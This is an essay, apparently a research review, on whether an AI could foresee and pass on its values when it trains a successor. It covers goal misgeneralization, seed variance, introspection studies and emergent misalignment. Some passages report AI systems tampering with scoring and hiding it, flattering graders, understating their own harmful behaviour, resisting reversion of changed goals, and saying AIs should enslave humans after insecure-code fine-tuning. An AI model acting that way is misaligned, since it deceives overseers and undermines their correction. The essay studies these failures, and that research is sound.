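The last reason is that developers discard AIs that pursue the objective function too directly. An AI that cared about the score itself might tamper with the scoring software, and its developers would notice and get rid of it, so the remaining AIs would tend to care about something else. Salib adds that an AI that hides its tampering could still survive. Ngo and colleagues also think training might reinforce a fixation on the scoring mechanism. If an author grades its successor, the equivalent is a successor that cares about the author's approval. Developers would probably discard successors that flatter the author crudely but keep some that do it subtly.

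These reasons make misgeneralization plausible, but they don't establish how often it will happen. Salib's example from real training is the agent that collected useless keys in mazes its designers had built to bring out that failure. Ngo and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that, other things being equal, a learner is more likely to pick up goals that correlate more consistently with reward. An author could use this rule to rank proxies, at least roughly, by how often each would have earned full reward.

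### When the author grades by its own values

Salib's AI trains its successor on the objective function that people gave it. Suppose the paper clip AI instead scored every attempt by its own judgement. When the successor cast its first clip, the AI would mark it down because the AI values bending, so the successor would never get the large rewards that would have taught it to value casting.

The AI can judge by its learned goal without being able to read that goal in its parameters. This considerably weakens the step in Salib's argument where he says that learned goals are locked away, and his bending-and-casting example no longer works as he tells it.

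But the successor still has to generalize from the marks, just as its maker had to generalize from the objective function. If all the clips that got high marks were made of steel wire, the successor may come to value steel wire.

A more capable successor will also produce things that its maker has never had to judge. Imagine that it invents a wire that curls into the shape of a paper clip when warmed. Nothing in the AI's training settled whether the successor has bent the metal. The AI will give the clip some mark, but that mark is a new extrapolation, and the AI might have answered differently if the question had been worded differently. Salib's point about new strategies therefore holds in a different form, because the author's values may have no settled answer in the situations where the successor's ability makes the most difference.

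An author also rarely controls the whole training signal. Brown and Young list reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can verify as one stage in training frontier models. A model that learns to write code that passes tests is in much the same position as Salib's successor, since the tests reward any strategy that passes, including ones the author would dislike. The author's feedback has to compete with this test-driven training, which may well be the part that makes the successor more capable.

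So Salib's conclusion that an AI would face roughly the same difficulty as people seems too strong for an author that does its own grading. His claim that the author has no guarantee of what its successor will learn still holds. The gap between the author's grades and the successor's goal might be tiny or enormous, and his argument offers no way to estimate it.

An author that passed on its values perfectly would also pass on any mistake its developers had made in shaping them. If they wanted paper clips but the author values bending, its successor will value bending too.

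### The replies to Salib

Salib first posted the paper in May 2023 and also published a shorter version on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers. Several readers there objected that an AI could improve itself without building a successor, by acquiring better knowledge of the world, running on better processors, or training many narrow systems to use as tools. One argued that people improve themselves with medication, meditation and deliberate practice, mostly without fear, and that a series of small safe steps would teach an AI enough to take larger ones.

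Salib, posting as petersalib, largely agreed. He suggested that the argument should cover only improvements that might change a model's goals in unplanned ways, and admitted that it is hard to say which those are. He thought gentler improvements were less likely to transform an AI's abilities. He also said that any improvement that is risky for people to make will be equally risky for an AI to make. This contradicts the case for self-knowledge, in which a person and an AI who make the same change to a model may know different things about it. Salib gave no argument for equal risk in his reply.

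Another reader asked why the AI couldn't change itself gradually, checking the result of each change and keeping backups. Salib answered that an AI whose goals had changed would not want to go back, because it would want to keep its new goals. He allowed that there might be some way to predict a change of values just before it happened, but he doubted it unless the AI had solved interpretability and could rigorously monitor the relevant parameters.

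This answer is convincing when the changed AI itself decides whether to restore the backup. But when the successor is a separate model, the author still exists and the developers still have the old files, so someone with the old goals can reject the new model. The author then has to detect a bad goal in a model that already exists, which may be easier than foreseeing one.

Some readers doubted that an AI would need much confidence before creating a more capable successor. One said that, facing the loss of everything they cared about, they would accept the risk of creating a far more capable child with only a rough, unverifiable approximation of their values. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, a forum post, argues in less detail than Salib that no capable agent would willingly create a more powerful one that might not share its goals. A commenter replied that, if this were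 true of all agents, nobody would have to worry about people building AI more powerful than themselves. People are trying to do so without knowing how to align it. Salib's prediction about what AIs will want is therefore less well supported than his claim about what they can foresee, and only the claim about foresight matters for an AI that writes training data because its developers have told it to.

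### One signal, many goals

In general, a training signal is finite, and many goals fit any finite signal. Salib remarks that the number of goals that correlate with an intended one may formally be infinite, and refers to a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 might have been following a rule that matches addition for those numbers but gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more, because their past sums fit both rules.

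Even a few gaps in the training signal leave many possible successors. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no situations are missing from it. A successor could answer them in 2²⁰ ways, a little over a million, and still score perfectly in training. Each added example that settles one situation halves the number of possible patterns. An author that foresaw 15 of the 20 situations and added examples to settle them would still leave 32 patterns, and in practice it wouldn't know that there were 20.

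*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. One of its examples is an agent trained to predict whether computer code is correct, where two possible goals lead to different predictions only on code that someone has written to mislead the agent. The paper proves a lemma that training in an ambiguous environment may result in goal misgeneralization, but the lemma doesn't determine which goal the agent will learn.

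When more than one pattern fits the training data, inductive bias determines which one a successor learns. This bias has several sources. The architecture, or the layout of the network, makes some patterns easier to represent than others. The optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, reaches some solutions sooner than others. The starting weights and the order of the data also affect where training ends up. An AI author normally writes the data and may decide their order. Even if its developers let it choose everything else, it would still need to know how each choice affects what the successor learns.

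A successor clever enough to work out what its author meant may still not adopt that goal. Ngo and colleagues argue that a simple optimization algorithm, rather than the model itself, selects the model's goals. The algorithm favours low training loss along with whatever the learner's biases favour, such as simple goals, whether or not those goals are desirable. In the example of truth and caution, "add a qualification" might well be simpler to learn than "match the wording to the evidence", even for a successor that understands which of the two its author had in mind.

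Inductive bias is also the only reason learning works at all, since a learner with no bias would answer the 20 missing questions at random. Whether an author can rely on it depends on whether anyone can predict it. Brown and Young found a way to do so in their mazes, and their mathematics shows where the bias enters. They describe each object by a list of features φ, such as its shape and colour. A short list of numbers w represents what the agent has learned, and a table S records how readily this kind of agent learns to care about each feature. The agent's value for an object is φ · Sw. If w starts at zero and the agent trains fully on a goal object g, its value for some other object φ′, as a fraction of its value for g, is

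(φ′ · SSᵀφ_g) / ‖Sᵀφ_g‖²

In an example with invented numbers, an agent trains on a red cross, and S has the entry 2 for crosses, 1 for red and 0 for every link between different features. The denominator is 2² + 1² = 5. A blue cross shares only the shape, so its value is 4/5 of the red cross's, while a red ring shares only the colour and gets 1/5. If the two entries in S are swapped, the blue cross gets 1/5 and the red ring gets 4/5. The agent trains on the same red cross in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from S.

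An author that knows its own values knows which object it wants the successor to fetch, but this knowledge doesn't directly give it S. Brown and Young obtained S by fitting 57 numbers to the observed choices of 298 agents, whose networks have 4.8 million parameters each. After fitting those numbers to agents with one stage of training, they could predict the preferences of agents with two. This counts against the pessimists' strongest claim, because the researchers did foresee how goals would generalize, though only in a toy world. But they did so by studying many similar learners, and an author with perfect self-knowledge could not have made the same predictions without such a study.

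### The same recipe with different seeds

A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, including the starting weights and the order of the training data. If two runs differ only in the seed but behave differently in new situations, nobody could have predicted the difference from the training recipe they share.

McCoy, Min and Linzen reported in 2020 that copies of the language model BERT with similar test scores varied widely in how they generalized. That year, a team led by Alexander D'Amour described the same problem across machine learning. Others found that the random seed used in a model's original training still mattered after fine-tuning, but they did not isolate the cause.

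Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, looked for the cause in an artificial world of 5,175 cities. They trained 278 small language models, changing only the random seed, on text that gave facts such as the distance between two numbered cities but never any coordinates. They then fine-tuned each model on a new task, working out the angle between two lines that each joined a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test mixed the two groups.

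The models' final losses in the original training all fell within a 5% band, but their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 models reached 0.30, and 216 scored in the range the researchers count as failure. Ordinary measurements did not reveal this difference. Most models did very well on new questions of the kind they had trained on, with a median accuracy of 0.89, whether or not they could handle the mixed ones. Only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest loss belonged to the successful group, about as many as a random 27 would contain. When the researchers combined one model's starting weights with another's data order, neither the weights nor the order reproduced the good result.

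They then tried to repair two of the bad models. Training a bad model to imitate a good one's output made the two models' outputs more alike but left the bad model no better at the mixed questions. Pulling its internal representation of the cities toward the good model's raised its accuracy to about 0.28. An author that supplies only text and grades is limited to something like the first method. If this result carried over to values, a successor could learn to reproduce its author's answers closely and still lack whatever made the author behave well in new situations.

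That condition may well not hold. These models were getting geometry questions wrong, which is a loss of skill, whereas goal misgeneralization requires competence. Nearly all the evidence also comes from an artificial world, although Yang and Park tested language models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, each of which has ten public versions that differ only in seed. After identical fine-tuning on facts about invented people, accuracy on questions that required combining two facts ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 in the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.54 in the larger. These ranges are much narrower than the sevenfold one, and both models are tiny by current standards.

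One of Yang and Park's results should encourage an author. When they fine-tuned seven of the original models with fourteen different seeds each, the fine-tuning seed mattered far less than the original seed, except for models near the borderline. An author usually fine-tunes an existing base model, so it might get much the same result each time from the same data. A simple readout from the pretrained model, before any fine-tuning, also helped predict which models would succeed. It ranked 7 of the 15 successful models in its top tenth, where chance would have put one or two. Still, Yang and Park found no measurement that reliably identifies the successful models.

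Studies of harmful behaviour are closer to the question of values. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports fine-tuning five models for each combination of base model and dataset, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about a billion parameters had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Fine-tuning made every model considerably more harmful than its base, so an observer could have predicted the direction of the change without knowing the seed, though not its exact size.

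Results vary more when the base model changes as well. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated areas. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced this in OpenAI's GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models from four families, with several seeds. Only two of the 12 showed it consistently across seeds, and larger models were more susceptible. An author that had seen what insecure code did to GPT-4o and expected the same of its successor would usually have been wrong, though knowing the successor's size would have helped somewhat. Schreiber and Goldstein also say that developers can often avoid the problem by stopping training earlier.

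In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), the outcome of one narrow fine-tuning task seems to have depended far more on the base model and the data than on chance. The researchers varied the learning schedule to look for other solutions, but found no strong run that fitted the data equally well and was better aligned overall. The model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could also be used to predict its alignment scores on them afterwards, so someone with access to the model's internals could have partly foreseen the outcome.

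Taken at face value, the seed studies rule out exact prediction from the recipe alone, but they don't show that a successor's values are largely random. None of them repeated the whole training of a large model and compared the values of the results. That experiment would settle how much chance matters to an author, and it would help decide whether an AI's own existence is good evidence that similar training will produce similar values.

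### Which flaws an AI would correct

Even perfect foresight would help only if the author wanted to fix what it foresaw. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that today's AIs understand their own weights no better than people understand their own neurons. They expect this to change eventually, and they think an AI that could improve itself probably would. But it would correct whatever it considered a flaw according to its preferences at the time.

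Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined, and is therefore likely to become more dangerous. Some people do grow kinder as they learn more about themselves, but Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to motives that people already have and that AIs lack by default. An AI that felt a tension between two strange drives would resolve it using its other strange drives. Even a trait its makers liked might not last. For example, an AI with something like human curiosity could decide on reflection that a plain calculation of the value of information works better, and replace its curiosity with that.

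Suppose an author knows it hedges but regards this as prudence. The author will foresee its successor's hedging and be pleased by it. More self-knowledge doesn't help, because the author's standard for judging itself has the same fault as its behaviour.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further than this argument requires. They assume that an AI won't start out caring about human welfare and conclude that it won't want to acquire that concern either. An author with mostly good values and a few bad habits is in a better position, since it can use the good values to judge the habits. How well today's models fit that description is an empirical question. Yudkowsky and Soares also put little trust in what models say about themselves, pointing out that language models will say they are hungry. When they asked ChatGPT in the summer of 2025 how it would like to be different, it answered that it would like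 better memory and a better grasp of emotion.

### Three questions that divide the two cases

Both sides can agree that a finite signal never determines a goal by itself, and that an author's judgement has some value. They disagree about three factual questions.

One question is whether models know anything about their own values that an outsider with the same records would miss.

They also disagree about whether models can predict training, which means judging what a different learner will make of particular data.

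An author that can't foresee what its successor will learn could instead train a candidate, test what it learned and try again. This would work only if the tests reveal the candidate's goal and the final successor turns out like the candidates.

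## Whether a model knows its own values better than outsiders do

A model that correctly describes itself as cautious may be repeating descriptions of chatbots, or of itself, from its training data. To test for privileged access, researchers therefore compare how well a model describes itself with how well an outsider, usually another language model, describes it from the same information.

The researchers also need to know the right answer, which is hard when the question is about goals. Owain Evans, who leads the AI safety group Truthful AI, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that people would have to work out what counts as a correct report of a model's desires before crediting the model with accurate ones. Most experiments avoid this problem by asking about behaviour, which researchers can measure, or about preferences that they trained into the model.

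### Predicting a single answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked language models how they would respond to particular prompts. For example, they might ask a model what the second letter of its response would be to an unfinished sentence about summits that stops at "Mount". If the model continues with "Fuji" when it sees the prompt alone, the right answer is "u".

"Looking Inward" fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on many questions about its own behaviour, with the correct answers. It then fine-tuned GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same number and mix of facts about Llama. If Llama had only those examples to go on, GPT-4o should have done at least as well. But on kinds of task that neither had trained on, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better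 than Llama did, by 49.4% to 36.6%. More data barely helped GPT-4o predict Llama, and its accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour, without telling it about the change. Where its behaviour had shifted, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If GPT-4o had relied on memorised facts about its old behaviour, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

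Binder and colleagues suspect that the model works out its answer internally and then reads off the letter it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed at longer responses. They did no better than a simple guess at predicting whether a film review they wrote would be positive, or what they would call the main character of a story. Models also had no advantage in predicting whether hints or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway their own answers, a question much more relevant here. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. Evans told Filan that the results were "signs of life" on a narrow task, and that questions about a model's goals are pretty far from the ones his team had asked.

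Critics also doubt that the comparison isolates self-knowledge. Llama and GPT-4o differ in their data and inductive biases, so each might be better at predicting itself without introspecting. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) therefore tested whether a model's answers about grammar predict the probabilities it gives to sentences better than a nearly identical model's answers do, and found no such advantage. According to Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models do predict themselves better than they predict other models, because the predictor and the target then have the same learned concepts, but this doesn't require explicit awareness of how they process information.

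If similarity explains the advantage, an author might also be unusually good at predicting a successor that closely resembles it. But any sibling model the developers have would then predict the successor just as well, and the author's self-knowledge would add little.

More recent comparisons have gone both ways. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained two small models to judge claims about how each would behave, and the model trained on claims about the other did as well as the model trained on claims about itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much a model's explanations help someone else forecast its behaviour. A model's own explanations helped more than those from models of other families, even stronger ones. Some of the models could draw on their written reasoning when explaining themselves, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma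 3 family, which produces no such reasoning. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

### Asking about internal states

Some experiments test more directly whether a model can observe what is going on inside it. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), researchers had models write a sentence and use it to judge their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Other models then judged the temperature from the same sentence. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, models were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's.

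*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined two experiments that had seemed more encouraging. In one, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal activity. Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could predict the labels from the input text as well as the models could. When they replaced the labels with ones unrelated to the text's meaning, the models did little better than chance.

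In the other experiment, by Anthropic, Claude models sometimes detected when researchers had inserted a concept into their internal activity. Singh and colleagues couldn't access those models, so they tested four open ones and added trials in which the prompt pushed the model toward a concept without any change to its internals. The models often reported an insertion anyway, so they may only have been detecting that something was odd.

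As the author of its answers, a model wouldn't need to observe its internals to know that it hedges. But this evidence weakens the hope that a model can observe which of its values led to an answer, while an outsider sees only the answer.

### Preferences that researchers put there

Reports about values are hard to check, but researchers can get around this by training a preference into a model and then asking about it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between options of one kind, such as condos or refrigerators. Five random weights from −100 to 100 set how much each character cared about attributes such as ceiling height or natural light. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character without showing the models the weights.

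The models picked up the preferences and could partly describe them. The weights they reported correlated with the weights they actually used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the two move together perfectly. The original models, which had not seen the choices, scored about 0.1 and 0. Further training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlation to about 0.75 on the other half. It also improved the models' reports about preferences they had before any of this training.

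These are good results for self-knowledge, since the models never read a description of their preferences. But Plunkett and colleagues compared them with untrained models, not with an outsider who had seen the same choices. Such an outsider could estimate the weights by regression, which is how the researchers found out which weights the models were using. The models' own reports are judged against those estimates and fall well short of matching them.

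In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. They then tried to reverse the resulting misalignment by fine-tuning on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they scored how harmful the model's responses were and asked it to rate itself on scales such as good versus evil. In one version, the model indicated its rating by choosing which of two languages to use when answering an unrelated question, with each language standing for one of the traits.

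Average harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.07 in the original models and 0.71 in those trained on wrong trivia, which rated their own harmfulness at 0.62. Self-ratings and measured harm had a rank correlation of 0.79 across all 15 versions. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that developers can get useful safety information by asking a model about itself.

Corrective training reduced the trivia models' measured harmfulness only to 0.43, but their self-rating fell to 0.14. The smaller models in particular went on behaving harmfully while describing themselves as mostly reformed. This stage is the more relevant one because an AI that trains its successor will have gone through corrective training. Vaugrante and colleagues didn't ask an outside model to make the same ratings from the training data, and someone who knew the effects of such data could probably have guessed that the models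 would be harmful.

Training can also teach a model a habit without teaching it to describe that habit. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised a model's compliance with a rule about ingredients from 4% to 90%, but lowered its score for stating its constraints on request from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The model's reports still predicted which ingredients it would avoid, and did so better than a probe that read its internal activity. A model asked to list its habits might therefore leave out one that it would admit to if asked about it specifically, and someone would have to suspect the habit before asking.

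If an author does describe itself in the training signal, the description can itself affect the model being trained. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers collected self-descriptions from a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned through fine-tuning on unpopular aesthetic preferences. Training the original GPT-4.1 on those descriptions misaligned it too, at a slightly higher rate, while descriptions from the original model had no similar effect. The researchers note that models are known to pass on traits through seemingly unrelated data, which may explain the result.

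### Strangers to themselves

The habits that matter to a model shaping its successor's goals include how often it gives in to a user who insists on a wrong answer, and on which subjects. Such habits are larger than details like the second letter of a word, but less conspicuous than a trait somebody has just trained in. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict them. The nine evaluations covered demographic bias, factual knowledge, giving in to pushback, choosing wrong answers that earn more points, lying under pressure, misusing tools under pressure, breaking an airline's rules, handing customers to human staff, and staged scenarios involving blackmail and similar acts.

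The twelve entries came from six companies or laboratories. Six were small or mid-sized models, and the other six were three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each run with and without reasoning.

Each evaluation has several conditions. In the pushback test, the conditions are exam subjects, and the model predicts how often it will abandon a correct answer in each subject when the user insists on another. Blandfort and Pawar then calculate the correlation, r, between the predicted and measured rates, which shows whether the model knows where it is more likely to give in. A model that gives the same prediction for every condition scores zero. The table gives correlations averaged over the evaluations and models.

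| What the forecaster was given | Model asked about itself | Same model asked about AI agents in general | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (other models' answers about themselves) |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | not tested | 0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4 as analyst) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (other models' answers about themselves) |

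The models' predictions were almost useless when they were given only a description. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, answered that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject. Blandfort and Pawar also tried a question closer to one about values, presenting the situation as a conflict between two values and asking which way the model would lean. The correlation was 0.09.

Seeing the exact questions helped, but the models did just as well when asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do, since the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error. The outsiders scored higher than the model itself, at 0.35, but this may partly be because their score comes from averaging many models' answers, and averages tend to be less noisy than any single forecast. For a fairer comparison, Blandfort and Pawar checked each model's answers against the behaviour of every model. The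 answers had a correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of the others. The gap should have been much wider if the answers were about that model in particular.

The best forecast of a model's behaviour came from the average measured behaviour of the other models, rather than from asking anyone. The two had a correlation of 0.53, since models tend to struggle in the same places.

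This raises the possibility that the models failed because they are so alike that there was nothing to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of a model's measurable behaviour is its own. Let r_pool be the correlation between its behaviour and the average of the other models, and let c be the highest correlation that anyone could reach given the noise in the measurements. The share that is specific to the model is

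1 − (r_pool / c)²

If r_pool were 0.6 and c were 0.9, the share would be 1 − 0.44, or 0.56. In the real data, it was about 0.04 for factual knowledge, where the models mostly agree on which subjects are hard, and up to about 0.97 on the airline tests. So on some evaluations there was plenty for a model to know about itself. But the airline tests are weak evidence against self-knowledge. Each model's score there rests on seven conditions, and the models saw only the opening of a long conversation, so they may have failed because they couldn't foresee how it would go.

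Blandfort and Pawar also tested whether models use their own records better than outsiders do. They gave each model its measured rates in some conditions and asked it to predict the rest, then gave the same record to Claude Sonnet 4, which did better, by 0.28 to 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4 might just be better at reading records, so they had each of the six smaller models read every model's record, including its own. The records were useful, but no more so to the model they described. The average correlation was 0.24 when the models read their own records and 0.25 when they read the others'.

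Larger models did not do detectably better. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the frontier models' self-reports beat the smaller models' by 0.02, with a margin of error from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. When the frontier models saw the exact questions, their predictions fit the smaller models about as well as they fit the frontier models.

### A flattering picture

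Models gave more favourable predictions when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they put their own rate 15 percentage points lower on average, and on factual knowledge, where a high score is good, they put themselves higher. In the scenarios involving blackmail, they gave predictions close to 0% even after reading all the emails and instructions they would face. Blandfort and Pawar compared the two framings after seeing the test results, so they call this comparison descriptive. But they had predicted in advance that the models would understate their harmful behaviour, and the models did.

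An author with the same bias would underestimate the habits it most needs to keep out of the training data it writes. If someone asked whether it gives vague answers to settled questions, it might well say that it rarely does but that other assistants often do. Its description of other assistants would then match its own examples better than its description of itself.

Models did better when they didn't have to admit to anything. When asked which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour, they reached a correlation of 0.22 without seeing the exact questions. Some of what looks like missing self-knowledge may therefore be reluctance to report, and Blandfort and Pawar say they can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting. But models did almost as well when asked about AI agents in general, which also requires no admission.

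Models may still have a little self-knowledge after all these comparisons. Their predictions from the exact questions added some information beyond the average behaviour of other models, with a partial correlation of 0.12. Most of this extra information came from the tests of demographic bias and pushback. It could also come from reading the questions well, since another careful reader might notice things that the average of other models misses.

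### Why teaching a model about itself changes it

If models don't know their own habits, developers could try to train them to. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour, taken from 151 categories of yes-or-no questions. In a typical training example, the model saw several questions of one kind and had to say how many out of 100 like them it would answer with yes. The correct answer was the rate measured for that model.

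After training, each model was far better at predicting its own answers in categories it hadn't trained on, but the training had also changed those answers. A model uses the same parameters to answer a question and to predict its answer, so adjusting them to improve its predictions can also change its behaviour.

Suppose a model says yes to 80 out of 100 questions of some kind, and its developers train it to report this. Training might leave it saying yes to only 70. It will now report 80, which is an accurate description of the model it used to be. The developers can measure it again, go back to the original model and train that on the new record:

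M₁ = train(M₀, behaviour of M₀), M₂ = train(M₀, behaviour of M₁), and so on

The rounds of training would stop once one produced a model that behaves as its training record says, though this isn't guaranteed to happen. In the single round that Blandfort and Pawar ran, Gemma 4 31B's behaviour hardly changed, so its new self-description was nearly right. Llama 3.3 70B's behaviour changed about five times as much, and its self-description partly matched its old behaviour instead. Evans raised the same difficulty in conversation with Filan, adding that a model might learn to give the same answer every time and behave in a way that makes it true.

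The improvement was also narrow, since training on rates improved the models' reports about rates but not their predictions about particular questions. When the researchers instead trained Llama as Binder and colleagues did, its accuracy in predicting single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its reports about general habits rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. On the test of demographic bias, part of the apparent gain came from the models' behaviour becoming more like that of other models, but some gain remained in all four models.

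### Why the results seem to conflict

Blandfort and Pawar's negative findings don't contradict those of Binder and colleagues, because the same training produced the same gains in four different families of models. The experiments measure different things. A model shown a prompt can compute its answer on the spot, so fine-tuning only has to bring out information the model already has. But the rate at which a model gives in across hundreds of conversations doesn't exist inside it at any one moment, just as people can't find out how often they interrupt others by thinking about one conversation. Blandfort and Pawar offer this explanation as a hypothesis and suggest testing it by looking for a model's own rates in its internal activity, which they didn't do.

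The disagreement with Vaugrante and colleagues has more to do with measurement. Vaugrante's team asked whether a model knows that it has become more harmful overall. Blandfort and Pawar's main score measures only whether the model knows in which conditions it does worse. A model that hedges on 90% of questions in every subject and accurately reports this would score zero. Both teams could therefore be right about the same model, because it might know that training had made it more harmful without knowing on which subjects it was most harmful.

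The strength of the trait probably matters as well. Fine-tuning raised the trivia models' harmfulness tenfold, and a model that gives hateful answers to most provocations may describe itself in the same hateful way. The differences between ordinary commercial models are subtler, and Blandfort and Pawar's models could rely on general ideas about AI assistants. Someone could test this by training one model to have traits of different strengths, then asking the model and an outsider with the same data to describe each trait.

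A model would probably notice if training had made it grossly different from what its developers described. It would be much less likely to notice that it hedges somewhat more than other models on medical questions, a kind of fault its developers might also miss. They could check by asking it a few hundred settled medical questions and counting the qualifications in its answers. The model could run the same test on itself, and would learn more from the count than from introspection.

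### What a model can know about its training

Knowing its training history could help an author even if it had no special insight into its present habits. Some of this knowledge would come from documents. A Claude model may be able to describe the constitution Anthropic uses to train it, but Anthropic has published the constitution, so outsiders can describe it too. Binder and colleagues make the same point about a model that correctly calls itself GPT-4o. The model probably learned this from fine-tuning data or its prompt.

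Models retain some of their training data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), researchers got models to reproduce a lot of the material from their later training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They counted output as recovered if it was close in meaning to the original, and estimated that ordinary text matching would have missed at least nine-tenths of it. Training a base model on the recovered material restored a meaningful part of the original model's performance. A model could presumably recall some of its own training in the same way. But the researchers were outsiders, and they extracted the material without the developers' files.

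A model may also have some sense of when it learned things. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned models in several stages and found that their internal activity reflected how recently they had trained on something. The models could use this information directly to answer questions about training order. Again, a simple probe of the models' internals could also read this information, and the developers know the order in which they supplied the data.

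There is much less reason to think a model can recall its scores. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the score changes the model's parameters but doesn't appear in anything the model reads. The model would have to infer from its own habits, for example, that its graders disliked confident mistakes, and the evidence above suggests that its beliefs about those habits mostly describe AI assistants in general. The developers have the scores on file, along with the random seeds, settings, data proportions and discarded versions, none of which the finished model could remember.

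Developers can also train a model to report what it knows about itself. For *Introspection Adapters* (2026), researchers trained many copies of a model, each with a known behaviour, and then trained one small add-on that makes any of these copies state its behaviour. They tested the add-on on copies that were not used to train it. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) starts from a fine-tuned model and its training data, and trains the model to report what it learned. In three cases where narrow training had produced broad misalignment, the reports mostly described the broad behaviour rather than just repeating the data. The method needs the training data or something similar, which a developer has and most other outsiders don't.

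With tools like these, people can collect whatever an author knows about itself, check it against the author's behaviour and use it in designing the next model. The author would keep an advantage if it were withholding something, but developers could hardly count on that to make its successor safer. Its other advantages are practical. It can read more of the records than a person can and apply what it reads to every example it writes. These advantages come from its speed and its access to the files, so a different AI with the same access would have them too.

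## Whether a model can predict what training data will teach

An AI that knew its own habits would still have to predict what its successor will learn from the training examples it writes, including any lessons that are only implicit in them. No one seems to have tested whether an AI can do this while training its real successor. The closest evidence comes from experiments whose results surprised the researchers, and from studies that asked models to predict the effects of training.

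### Insecure code and old bird names

The best-known example of training data having an unexpected effect is the emergent misalignment that insecure code can cause. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with programming. Each answer contained only code with a security flaw, with no warning to the user. The researchers expected the model to learn only this bad habit, and it did write insecure code for more than 80% of new requests. But in conversations unrelated to code, it also began to give illegal advice, praise Nazi ideology and claim that AIs should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

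Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training a model simply to stop refusing harmful requests. The effect also largely disappeared when the researchers kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it, for example to study its flaws. The flaws alone therefore can't explain the change. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model picks up on the intention the answers seem to reveal.

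Evans, who worked on the study, offered a partial explanation in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. An assistant that is honest about everything except Python code would almost never appear in the text the model first learned from. Generally malicious characters are much more familiar from that text, so training can more easily lead the model to adopt one. If he is right, the spread comes from inductive bias, and a forecaster would need to know which characters a model can easily learn to adopt.

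Betley and colleagues don't regard this as goal misgeneralization, because the bad behaviour is diffuse and serves no particular goal. Whoever writes the training data would still want to foresee it, since nobody intended the data to teach it.

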